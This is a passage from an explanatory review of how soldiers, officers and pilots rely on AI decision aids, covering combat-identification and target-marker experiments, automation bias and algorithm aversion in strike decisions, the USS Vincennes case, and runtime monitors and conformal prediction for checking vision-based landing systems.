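Either change nearly doubles the share of friends called hostile, so a commander who counted only those mistakes could not tell which had happened. But the remedies differ. Soldiers who have become too ready to say "hostile" need different training or different rules on when to use the label, while those who have become worse at telling friends from enemies need a clearer picture or less clutter.

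How readily an aid marks something as a target can affect how readily its user does. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 students to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, sometimes with software that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The software was right in 83% of images and had a *d*′ of about 2 at both settings. At one setting it marked 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines; at the other it marked 24% and missed 10%.

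Students who did not know about the settings became readier to report a mine when the software did. Students who had been told about the false-alarm rate hardly changed, and they trusted the software more, but the information did not improve their *d*′. After some practice, the students were right 84% of the time without the software and 81% and 82% of the time with it. An aid may therefore change what its users report without making them better at the task.

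The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint were biased towards answering "enemy". They called 85% of enemies and 31% of friends hostile, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about −0.3. Both values are rough because the averages combine easy and difficult camouflage. When the uniform was an almost even blend of the two patterns, soldiers were wrong half the time, so their answers depended only on how ready they were to say "enemy". Neither the box nor the glow clearly changed how often they were wrong, which is unsurprising because the markers showed where the figure was but not whose side he was on.

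In a follow-up experiment, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano added that information. The display labeled the figure as a friend or an enemy and showed how uncertain the software was. Participants were cautious about calling the figure an enemy when he was easy to identify, but less cautious when he was far away. The researchers take this as a sign that participants relied more on the aid at a distance. The evidence is indirect, because distance could also have changed how participants weighed mistaking a friend for an enemy against mistaking an enemy for a friend. If the researchers are right, people rely most on an aid when they are least able to check it. The software also has less detail to work with when the figure is far away.

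### When nobody answers the signal

The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues studied combat identification aids, which are meant to stop soldiers from firing on their own side. In research from 2001 that Monfort and colleagues cite, they found that an unreliable aid affected performance on difficult tasks but not on easy ones, which people did well anyway.

Some combat identification aids send a signal towards a person or vehicle, and equipment carried by friendly troops sends a reply. A reply means "friend", but the lack of one means only "unknown", because civilians do not carry the equipment and a friendly soldier's set may be broken, blocked or out of power.

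Suppose a soldier can see 100 people: 50 friends, 30 civilians and 20 enemies. If 90% of the friends' sets reply, the 55 people who do not reply are five friends, 30 civilians and 20 enemies. The chance that a person is an enemy therefore rises from 20% to 36% when there is no reply, but a soldier who treated silence as proof would be wrong nearly two times in three.

If cold weather drains the batteries and only 70% of the friends' sets reply, friends make up 23% of the people who do not reply, up from 9%. The soldier's display looks the same as before, so he cannot tell that a missing reply is now a weaker reason to shoot. Marking every silent figure in red would make matters worse, because the colour would encourage soldiers to say "hostile" without giving them any new information.

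### Markers in the wrong place

Even if an aid identifies a target correctly, a small misalignment can put the marker well away from it. The sideways error is the distance to the target multiplied by the tangent of the misalignment angle, so a marker that is 3° off lands about 16 metres from a target 300 metres away. If people are standing 20 metres apart, the marker is closer to the target's neighbour than to the target, but the soldier has only that neighbour to rule out. If they are half a metre apart, about 30 people stand between the marker and the target.

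In *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (2019), Army researchers Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq had 18 soldiers use realistic sensor controls to find one armed person in a long row of unarmed people on a simulated thermal display. Markers for the target were exact or between 1° and 4° off. Exact markers cut search time by about 30% at the closest range and 60% at the farthest. At the farthest range, searches with a marker 4° off took about eight seconds longer than with an exact one, but about 23 seconds less than with no marker.

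In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (2024), Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues repeated the test with crowds of different densities and analysed the results of 29 soldiers. Soldiers had 60 seconds to find each target. The table shows their results at the farthest range, averaged over all densities.

| Marker | Average time saved compared with no marker | Targets found in time |
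|---|---|---|
| Exact | 21.2 seconds | 99.3% |
| 1° off | 18.1 seconds | 98.6% |
| 3° off | 13.4 seconds | 94.9% |
| 5° off | 12.9 seconds | 94.5% |
| None | – | 70.6% |

In the densest crowds at this range, soldiers without a marker found only 39% of the targets in time. Search time rose most when the marker's error grew from 1° to 3°, possibly because of the sensor's zoom. The zoomed view was 2.7° wide, so a soldier who centred it on a marker that was 1° off could still see the target, but one whose marker was 3° off could not and had to search again. Developers might therefore do better to compare a marker's error with the width of the soldier's view than to aim for one fixed limit.

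Even the worst markers in these two experiments were better than none, but the task made inaccurate markers easier to use. Every scene contained exactly one armed person, the marker always pointed in roughly the right direction, and nobody carried a tool that looked like a rifle. Soldiers who found no weapon beside the marker therefore knew to keep looking. On a real street there may be no armed person, and a misplaced marker could make a soldier suspect whoever is standing under it. Graybeal and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot study in which soldiers searched a smaller area, and distant markers that were 4° off were hardly better than none.

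The experiments also provide limited evidence on misidentification. The 2024 study accepted any choice within 1.35° of the target. That is about 2.4 metres at 100 metres, so in a row of people half a metre apart, a soldier could choose someone four places away and be scored as correct. The 2019 study accepted only choices within half a metre, and more than 99% of the choices soldiers made in time met that standard. Soldiers evidently can correct for a misplaced marker when the weapon is clearly visible and they have up to 90 seconds.

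Misplaced route markers may be harder to correct than misplaced target markers. A soldier can see that a target marker is off when an armed person is standing near it, but a waypoint is often only a spot on the ground. A soldier who reaches the wrong spot may see nothing that contradicts the display.

Accurate guidance helps people on foot. In an Army field study, *A Comparison of Soldier Performance Using Current Land Navigation Equipment*, Glumm, Marshak and colleagues (1998) found that soldiers walked less distance between waypoints and used less mental effort with a helmet display than with the standard equipment of the time. But in *Getting to the Objective*, Walters warns that soldiers trust automated navigation too much and lose track of where they are. If the guidance fails, they have to spend time and attention finding their position on a map, possibly at the worst moment of a mission.

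### Fatigue, fear and live fire

The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint fired by squeezing a trigger on a hand-held controller. Nobody shot back, and killing a friend had no consequences. In combat, fear might make soldiers more likely to call a figure hostile, or knowing that the figure could really die might make them more careful. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, so its *c* of about −0.3 is a poor guide to how often soldiers would fire on friends in combat.

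Researchers sometimes exclude data that fatigue may have affected. Gardony and colleagues removed 12% of trials, mostly ones in which a soldier had not looked at the approaching figure within five seconds, partly to exclude drowsy participants. This makes it easier to compare a box with a glow, but a sentry who has been awake for 30 hours will also sometimes fail to look. A marker might help him more than it helps a rested soldier, or he might be more likely to follow a wrong one.

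Graybeal and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their laboratory gave soldiers nearly ideal conditions, and that time pressure could make people rely more on a display. Beyeler's *Assessing the efficacy of visual augmentations for high-stress navigation* describes the effectiveness of arrows, compasses and small maps under high stress as unexplored. Greater motivation could make soldiers rely on a display less. Monfort and colleagues expect soldiers to try harder than their participants did, but doubt that anyone can keep checking false markers through a long watch in which little happens.

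A screen or virtual headset also shows less of the surroundings than a soldier would see in the field. The civilians in the windows appeared no more than 31° from the centre of view, while a real threat can come from the side or from behind. Live fire adds recoil, smoke and noise. If recoil shifts a helmet by one degree, every marker in the display moves with it, and the soldier has to notice the error while under fire.

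## Over-trust and distrust of AI in decisions to use force

Experiments on decisions to use force have had mixed results. In some, participants followed an AI's wrong advice, as pilots and soldiers often do in simulators. In others, military personnel ignored AI advice, or trusted it less than the same kind of advice from a person. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. This can do as much harm as automation bias, for example if a commander dismisses a correct warning that a convoy is carrying civilians.

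### Changing an answer after advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants judged from uncertain visual evidence whether targets were enemy combatants or civilians, then decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its own view, sometimes disagreeing at random, and participants often reversed their judgement when it disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

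Random disagreement contains no information about the target, so reversing a judgement because of it lowers the accuracy of anyone who does better than guessing. If people are right 70% of the time, the robot disagrees at random in half of all cases, and they reverse 60% of those judgements, their accuracy falls to 58%. Still, a participant who believed the robot was usually right had a reason to reconsider when it disagreed, particularly if the picture was unclear.

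In a larger experiment with a lower-stakes task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy by looking at the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some of these features partly or fully hidden.

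In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. About half of the advice was wrong, whatever the description.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI rose and then levelled off as people knew more about AI. People with the least background were slightly averse to it. Those with a little background were the most likely to over-rely on it, perhaps because they knew what AI could do but not where it failed. Those with the most background were closer to relying on it appropriately. But few participants had real expertise, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

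*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on the same task, because members of the public don't normally identify enemy aircraft. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

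Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The civilians identified 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, while the cadets took part in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

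Knowledge of AI is a less likely explanation on this evidence. The cadets knew more about AI, but neither background in AI nor general attitudes to it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. This does not quite contradict the earlier experiment, because the analysis tested for a steady increase or decrease with knowledge and could easily have missed a rise that then levelled off.

### Approving strikes and holding fire

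*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that recreated the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

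*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research. It reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study.

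These results seriously challenge the idea that officers will automatically approve whatever an AI recommends, because the sample was large and military and the system resembled one in actual use. The participants approved strikes less often when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from humans, but that does not show that they approved too few AI strikes. If officers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80% of those that AI proposes, but only 70% of each are justified, they still approve too many AI strikes even though they trust the AI less than they trust the analysts.

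In one study, 81 Australian officer cadets neither deferred to an AI nor resisted it. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed the cadets short scenes filmed with actors. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. A stranger walked into view with a gun, a camera or a phone, and the cadet could shoot by clicking the mouse. The rules of engagement required positive identification of hostile intent.

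Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. Some had labels like those of object-recognition software, with a box around each object and a name beside it. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, so the researchers could test whether correct labels helped and wrong ones did harm. They detected neither effect. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight.

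The study could have missed a moderate effect because the cadets made only 972 decisions in total. If the clips were split equally among correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, and cadets were right about 80% of the time, the study would have missed a true difference of five percentage points between two kinds of clip roughly two times in three. The labels also named objects without recommending whether to shoot. A wrong label on a rifle is easier to dismiss than a message that the person holding it has fired on friendly troops before.

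People may object to an AI's moral advice even if they accept its information. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, compared a robot adviser with a human one. One participant found the robot "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". Others doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. None of the participants advised by the robot wrote that they had followed it blindly. However, participants' written reasons are weak evidence of how they behaved, because people can be influenced by advice without realising it.

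### Scoring correct and wrong advice separately

An acceptance rate shows how often people follow an aid, but not whether they follow it at the right times. To measure that, researchers have to know which advice was correct, then calculate the share of correct advice people accepted and the share of wrong advice they accepted. Someone with good judgement has a high share for correct advice and a low share for wrong advice. Two officers who each accept 80 out of 100 recommendations can differ greatly. If 80 of the recommendations are correct, one officer might accept exactly those, while the other accepts 60 correct ones and all 20 wrong ones.

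Even separate scores for over-trust and distrust can mislead if researchers ignore people's first answers. Kahn and colleagues report automation bias in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the civilians', and algorithm aversion in 44.4% and 45.1%, respectively. They conclude that participants were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But these percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the 3.9% understates how often cadets gave way when the AI was wrong.

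The 44.4% is much harder to interpret. The paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it, and reports selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But its total for the cadets is 516 trials, and the design would produce about 524 without that selection, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four out of nine rounds. If half of the advice was correct, about 258 trials had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of them, or 89%, as aversion.

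Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of the 229 cases the cadet must have already been right, seen the AI agree and kept the answer. The paper acknowledges that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, and not only because they distrust the AI. The similar figures for cadets and civilians are therefore not evidence that the two groups distrusted the AI equally. To measure distrust, researchers would have to count only the trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right.

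What counts as too much trust also depends on what people can know about the aid. Write *a* for a person's own accuracy on a choice between two options and *r* for the aid's reliability. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*a*].

If participants believe that an extensively tested algorithm is right 80% of the time, those who are right 52% of the time should nearly always defer to it, because it would be right in 79% of disagreements. For those who are right 77% of the time, the figure is 54%, so it hardly matters whose answer they choose. Some of the gap between civilians and cadets may therefore reflect a sensible response to their own abilities.

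Only about half of the advice was correct, so it contained no information, and following it did not help anyone who was more accurate than chance. Participants could not learn this, because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiment is good evidence that people will give up correct answers when an unreliable aid that sounds well tested contradicts them, but weaker evidence that the participants were irrational to do so.

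### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The table compares the conditions under which participants made their decisions.

| Study | Participants answered before seeing the advice | Evidence they could check | Was the advice right? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes | Uncertain visual evidence | Disagreement was random | Participants often reversed their judgements |
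| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes | Aircraft features, some hidden | About half the time | People with a little background in AI relied on it most |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | The same aircraft features | About half the time | Cadets followed wrong advice less than civilians did |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Main comparison was AI against human sources | Personnel trusted AI less, especially with high collateral damage |
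| Dobos and colleagues | No | Direct view in a video | Both correct and wrong labels | Labels had no detectable effect |

High stakes may make people more cautious, as the Israeli result suggests. Some of that caution is good judgement and not aversion. Let *C* be the harm of striking a wrong target and *B* the cost of passing up a right one. An officer who wants to minimise harm should approve a strike only if the chance that the target is right exceeds

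*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong strike and a missed valid strike are equally bad, the officer should approve a recommendation only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and the officer should reject a recommendation that is 80% likely to be correct. This explains why approvals should fall as expected civilian harm rises, but it would explain a larger fall for AI than for human intelligence only if the participants thought the AI less accurate.

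High stakes alone do not protect people from bad advice, though. Participants in Holbrook's simulation often gave in to it when deciding whether to kill. Nobody could die in any of these experiments, so the stakes differed only in what participants were asked to imagine.

Time pressure does not clearly explain the differences in results either. Advice changed many answers when people had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, but it had no detectable effect when they had about 20 seconds to watch the stranger in the Australian clips, which is also a short time. No study in the table gave the same people the same decision with more and less time and reported how that changed their response to wrong AI advice.

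Expertise can mean knowledge of AI or skill at the task, and skill seems more important here. A person who can recognise an aircraft unaided can compare wrong advice with their own judgement. The quality of the evidence matters for the same reason. Australian cadets watched the stranger directly, while Holbrook's participants worked from uncertain images. This is probably the best single explanation for their different results, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in what the AI told them. The aid mattered more when the task was hard, as it did with the combat identification aids that Dzindolet and her colleagues studied.

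None of the five studies directly compared asking people for an initial judgement with showing them the AI's advice from the start, so it is uncertain whether answering first helps them resist wrong advice. It might, since they have to look at the evidence first and may not want to change their answer. Participants most clearly gave in to wrong advice in the studies that asked for a first answer, but this could be detected only because there was a first answer to compare with the final one. In the Australian and Israeli designs, there would be no visible change of mind if the AI had shaped a person's view from the start.

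The difference between surveys and simulations doesn't explain the studies' conflicting results well. Dobos and colleagues say that earlier research relied on surveys alone, whereas they observed choices in realistic scenes. They found no effect in their simulation, but Holbrook found a strong one, also in a simulation. The aircraft experiments were surveys, but they recorded people's choices and not just their opinions. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler planned an experiment for the Israeli project that combines a survey with simulated decisions.

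More importantly, all of these experiments study individuals apart from their units. In service, an officer's orders may determine how much to rely on the AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The unit would then over-rely on it even if no officer had any automation bias. They see something like this in Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to find suspected combatants. According to early press reports, operators had only seconds to approve each target. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

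Targeting systems may also produce far more recommendations than any participant in an experiment sees. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. An officer working a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each AI recommendation. At that rate, reluctance to trust AI would do little to limit the number of strikes. If officers approved 90% of the human analysts' targets and only half of the AI's, they would still approve about 90 strikes a year from the analysts and about 9,100 from the AI. Shereshevsky worries mainly that this could cause enormous destruction even if every strike were lawful.

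### Do explanations improve judgement or only raise acceptance?

If people reject good advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, an obvious remedy is explainable AI, which is software that shows its reasons. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Together with Shereshevsky's account, this is good evidence that information about the basis for a recommendation can close the gap between AI and human sources.

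The gap may have closed because approval of AI-recommended targets rose, approval of human-recommended ones fell, or both. Either way, the benefit depends on whether officers became better at separating justified strikes from unjustified ones. The invented figures below show how two explanations could both reduce aversion but differ in their effect on this ability. The aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct.

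| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Right decisions | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62% | 70 | 1.0 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% | 78 | 1.0 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 68 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 71% | 85 | 2.1 |

Here *d*′ measures how well the officer tells correct advice from wrong advice, using the same formula as for telling enemies from friends. The persuasive explanation leaves *d*′ unchanged but makes the officer more willing to accept advice. If a study measured only acceptance, that explanation would score highest. Because so many recommendations are correct, the explanation increases the number of right decisions from 70 to 78, but it also increases the number of wrong strikes from six to ten. If wrong strikes are much worse than missed targets, the officer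 was better off without the explanation.

In the aircraft experiment, information about the adviser made cadets more likely to accept its advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so cadets could not use the description to judge whether a particular piece of advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible if better-tested aids were more accurate.

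How an AI aid explains its recommendations can also affect how much people trust them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, in which the most effective designs encouraged people to think critically about the AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An officer told only that a building "matches the pattern of a command post" has little to check. If the aid also showed the date and source of the image, the officer might see that the evidence is two years old.

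A model's explanation of its own advice may repeat the mistake in that advice, so the original evidence is usually more useful to an officer than more of the model's reasoning. The evidence helps only if the officer understands it. An infantry commander might be unable to interpret an unprocessed radar picture that an analyst would find very useful.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and other data on the crew's displays. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

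The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code, a radio signal that helps to identify an aircraft, but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Members of the crew nevertheless reported a descending F-14 fighter, and the captain fired based on such reports. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. They suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how some of the crew read the data.

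The crew therefore contradicted correct data, but there is little sign that they considered the system's answer and distrusted it because it came from a computer, so their error should not be called aversion. Greater trust in Aegis would not necessarily have prevented it, since people can misread a display they trust completely. Patriot missile crews faced a different problem in 2003, when their system made wrong identifications and three people died.

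A modern aid could have compared the reported descent with the recorded climb and warned the captain of the mismatch. The warning might have saved the airliner, because it would have pointed to a specific fact that someone could check in a second or two. But the captain would still have had to choose whether to believe the warning or his crew, who were telling him that a fighter was approaching.

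## Detecting a deviation while the system is in use

Pilots and soldiers seldom learn whether a recommendation was right, so they need another way to tell when an aid has become less accurate. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs during use and warns when the aid's input or output looks untrustworthy. The table compares four kinds of monitor with runtime assurance, in which a simpler function takes control when the system reaches a safety limit.

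| Safeguard | Input | Calculation | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar input | The picture, or values inside the model | Compares them with values from training | A warning, or no advice | The picture seems normal by the chosen measures, but the model gets it wrong |
| Calibrated confidence | The model's scores | Converts them into probabilities that match past accuracy | A percentage or a margin of error | Conditions differ from those used for calibration |
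| Conformal prediction | The model's scores, and cases with known answers | Finds the margin that covers a chosen share of right answers | A set of possible answers | Conditions change, or the set becomes too large to be useful |
| Comparison with an independent sensor or model | Two or more measurements of the same thing | Checks whether they agree within their expected errors | A warning of a mismatch | All the sources are wrong in the same way |
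| Runtime assurance | The aircraft's position and motion | Predicts whether an escape manoeuvre would still work | A change to the pilot's commands | The map or aircraft model is wrong, or no physical limit describes the danger |

### Checking for unfamiliar pictures

Researchers have tested several of these safeguards on software that finds the runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on artificial images and tested it on 2,212 artificial images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

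They then added three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path the detector was intended for. Another measured the picture's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and variety of pixel values, and rejected the picture if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The third examined numbers from the detector's last layer and rejected a box if they fell outside the ranges recorded for correct boxes during training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

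| Monitor | Wrong results rejected, per 100 images | Right results rejected, per 100 images | Share of rejections that were justified | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the detector | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% | 17.7% |

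Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2 to 10.5 per 100 images, mainly by rejecting 41% of all images. The error rate among the images they accepted hardly fell. If images had been rejected at random, 20% of the rejections would have been justified, so the checks on position and picture properties were barely better than chance on this test. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each type, and better ones may reject fewer good results.

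The monitor of picture properties was far more effective when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest simulated sensor noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor rejected all of them. But it also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, although the detector was still right on 68% of those. With a medium level of a blur that imitates frosted glass, the detector's error rate rose to 39%, but the monitor caught only about one error in six, presumably because the blur left the four properties close to normal.

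The monitor that checks the detector's internal values caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. It examines the boxes the detector draws, so it may have had nothing to examine when the detector drew none. This is a serious weakness in a soldier's aid, where failing to mark an enemy can be the most dangerous error.

Detectors of unfamiliar input also cannot notice a change in what a familiar picture means, as when friendly forces start using captured tanks.

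### How many warnings are justified

A monitor that catches most errors can still give mostly false warnings if the aid is seldom wrong. Suppose 2% of an aid's advice is wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice. Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and the monitor flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 right ones, so only 16 of its 65 warnings, or about one in four, are justified. To raise that share to about three in four, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% without missing more errors.

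The absence of a warning is more informative. Only four of the 935 recommendations that the monitor does not flag are wrong, an error rate of 0.4% compared with 2% for all recommendations.

A monitor whose warnings are mostly false can still be useful, depending on how accurate the pilot would be without the advice. The aid is right in 49 of the 65 flagged cases, or 75%. In those cases, a pilot who would be right 85% of the time unaided should set the advice aside, while one who would be right 60% of the time should follow it. The comparison is harder in practice because the haze that triggers a warning may also make the pilot less accurate, and deciding unaided takes time.

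Suppose the aid then deteriorates until 15% of its advice is wrong. If the monitor's two rates stay the same, it gives about 163 warnings per 1,000 recommendations, and 74% of them are justified. But pilots who learnt to ignore warnings when three in four were false may keep ignoring them.

### Margins of error and sets of answers

An aid can withhold advice when its own confidence is low, which helps only if that confidence is calibrated. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points such as the corners of a runway and to give a margin of error for each. The usual penalty in this kind of training, for a single coordinate, is

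½(*e*/*σ*)² + ln *σ*,

where *e* is the actual error and *σ* is the typical error that the network predicted. If the actual error is 4 pixels, the penalty is 8 for a prediction of 1 pixel, about 1.9 for 4 pixels and about 3.0 for 20 pixels. Training therefore discourages both overconfidence and needlessly wide margins.

The network's uncertainty margins were well calibrated on a collection of runway images. But Valentin and colleagues warn that the margins may be far too narrow for unfamiliar images, so the network's confidence is a poor way to detect deviations caused by new conditions.

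Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one in a stated share of cases, called the coverage rate. Suppose developers want 90% coverage and have 99 labelled pictures that the model did not see in training. For each picture, they record how far the model's confidence in the right label fell short of 100%. They sort the 99 shortfalls and take the 90th smallest. If that shortfall is 70 percentage points, the aid will show every label that the model gives at least 30% confidence.

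A new picture from the same conditions also has a shortfall, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. There is at least a 90% chance that it is among the first 90, in which case the set includes the right label. A soldier might see "tank" for one picture and "tank or tractor" for the next, and would know that the second needs a closer look. The method does not require an accurate model, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

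Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to the box a detector draws around a runway. Later stages of a landing system need a box that contains the whole runway, but ordinary detectors often cut off an edge. The researchers used images in which the runway's position was known to calculate how far to move each side outward, aiming to enclose the whole runway in at least 70% of cases. Their four versions did so in 74% to 77% of cases, with boxes on average 11% to 16% longer and wider.

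Coverage exceeded the target because the researchers divided the permitted 30% of failures equally among the four sides. This method is cautious because it allows for the sides failing in different images. A landing system would need far more than 70% coverage, which would require wider boxes. The guarantee also holds only if the calibration images match the conditions in use. Even then, it applies only to average coverage, which can be high by day and low at night.

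A pilot can also use conformal prediction to choose what share of dangerous situations may pass without a warning. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a manoeuvre in which a test pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. The aircraft's characteristics were uncertain, and the manoeuvre became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity). The software predicted the aircraft's motion a quarter of a second ahead and compared it with earlier simulated runs, both safe and unsafe. In tests on 500 further runs, the share of unsafe runs without a timely warning stayed within the chosen limit.

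This guarantee covers missed warnings but not false ones. Its strength also depends on how many unsafe examples the developers have. With the 50 that Feldman and colleagues used, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below one in 51, or about 2%, unless it warns all the time. A quarter of a second is roughly a person's reaction time to a simple signal, so a pilot might still be too late. A simpler rule that only checked whether the predicted acceleration was close to the limit performed at least as well. The more complicated method would be most useful where no single number can measure the danger.

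### Comparison with an independent source

Satellite-navigation receivers can often detect a faulty satellite because they receive more signals than they need to calculate a position. If one signal is wrong, the measured distances do not fit any single position. Valentin and colleagues adapted this check to runway pictures. Their software estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from the points the network has found, calculates where those points should appear in the picture given that estimate, and measures the mismatch. It allows a larger mismatch for points with wide margins of error.

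If the network places one corner on a taxiway, the four corners may no longer fit the known shape of the runway, which would reveal the error even if the network is confident about all of them. But four corners provide only eight coordinates, and calculating the aircraft's position and orientation uses six, leaving two for detecting errors. If all four corners shift together, they may fit a runway seen from a slightly different position, and the software will then accept a wrong answer.

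Comparing two models has the same weakness. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from a cause that makes both wrong at once, such as snow missing from their shared training pictures, that figure rises to about 2.6%. Zouzou and colleagues compared two runway detectors trained on the same images and found no clear correlation between how closely one detector's boxes matched the runway and how closely the other's did. This suggests that different designs can make different errors, but it does not show that they would do so in unfamiliar weather.

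A different kind of sensor or source is usually a better check than a second model using the same camera. For example, a radio position report from a friendly vehicle's crew does not depend on how the vehicle looks. The report still has to be matched to the right vehicle, and a disagreement does not show which source is wrong.

### Taking over at a safety limit

Runtime assurance can prevent some accidents without checking whether the advice was right. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which monitors a jet's path and the terrain. If the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. This can save pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness during a hard turn.

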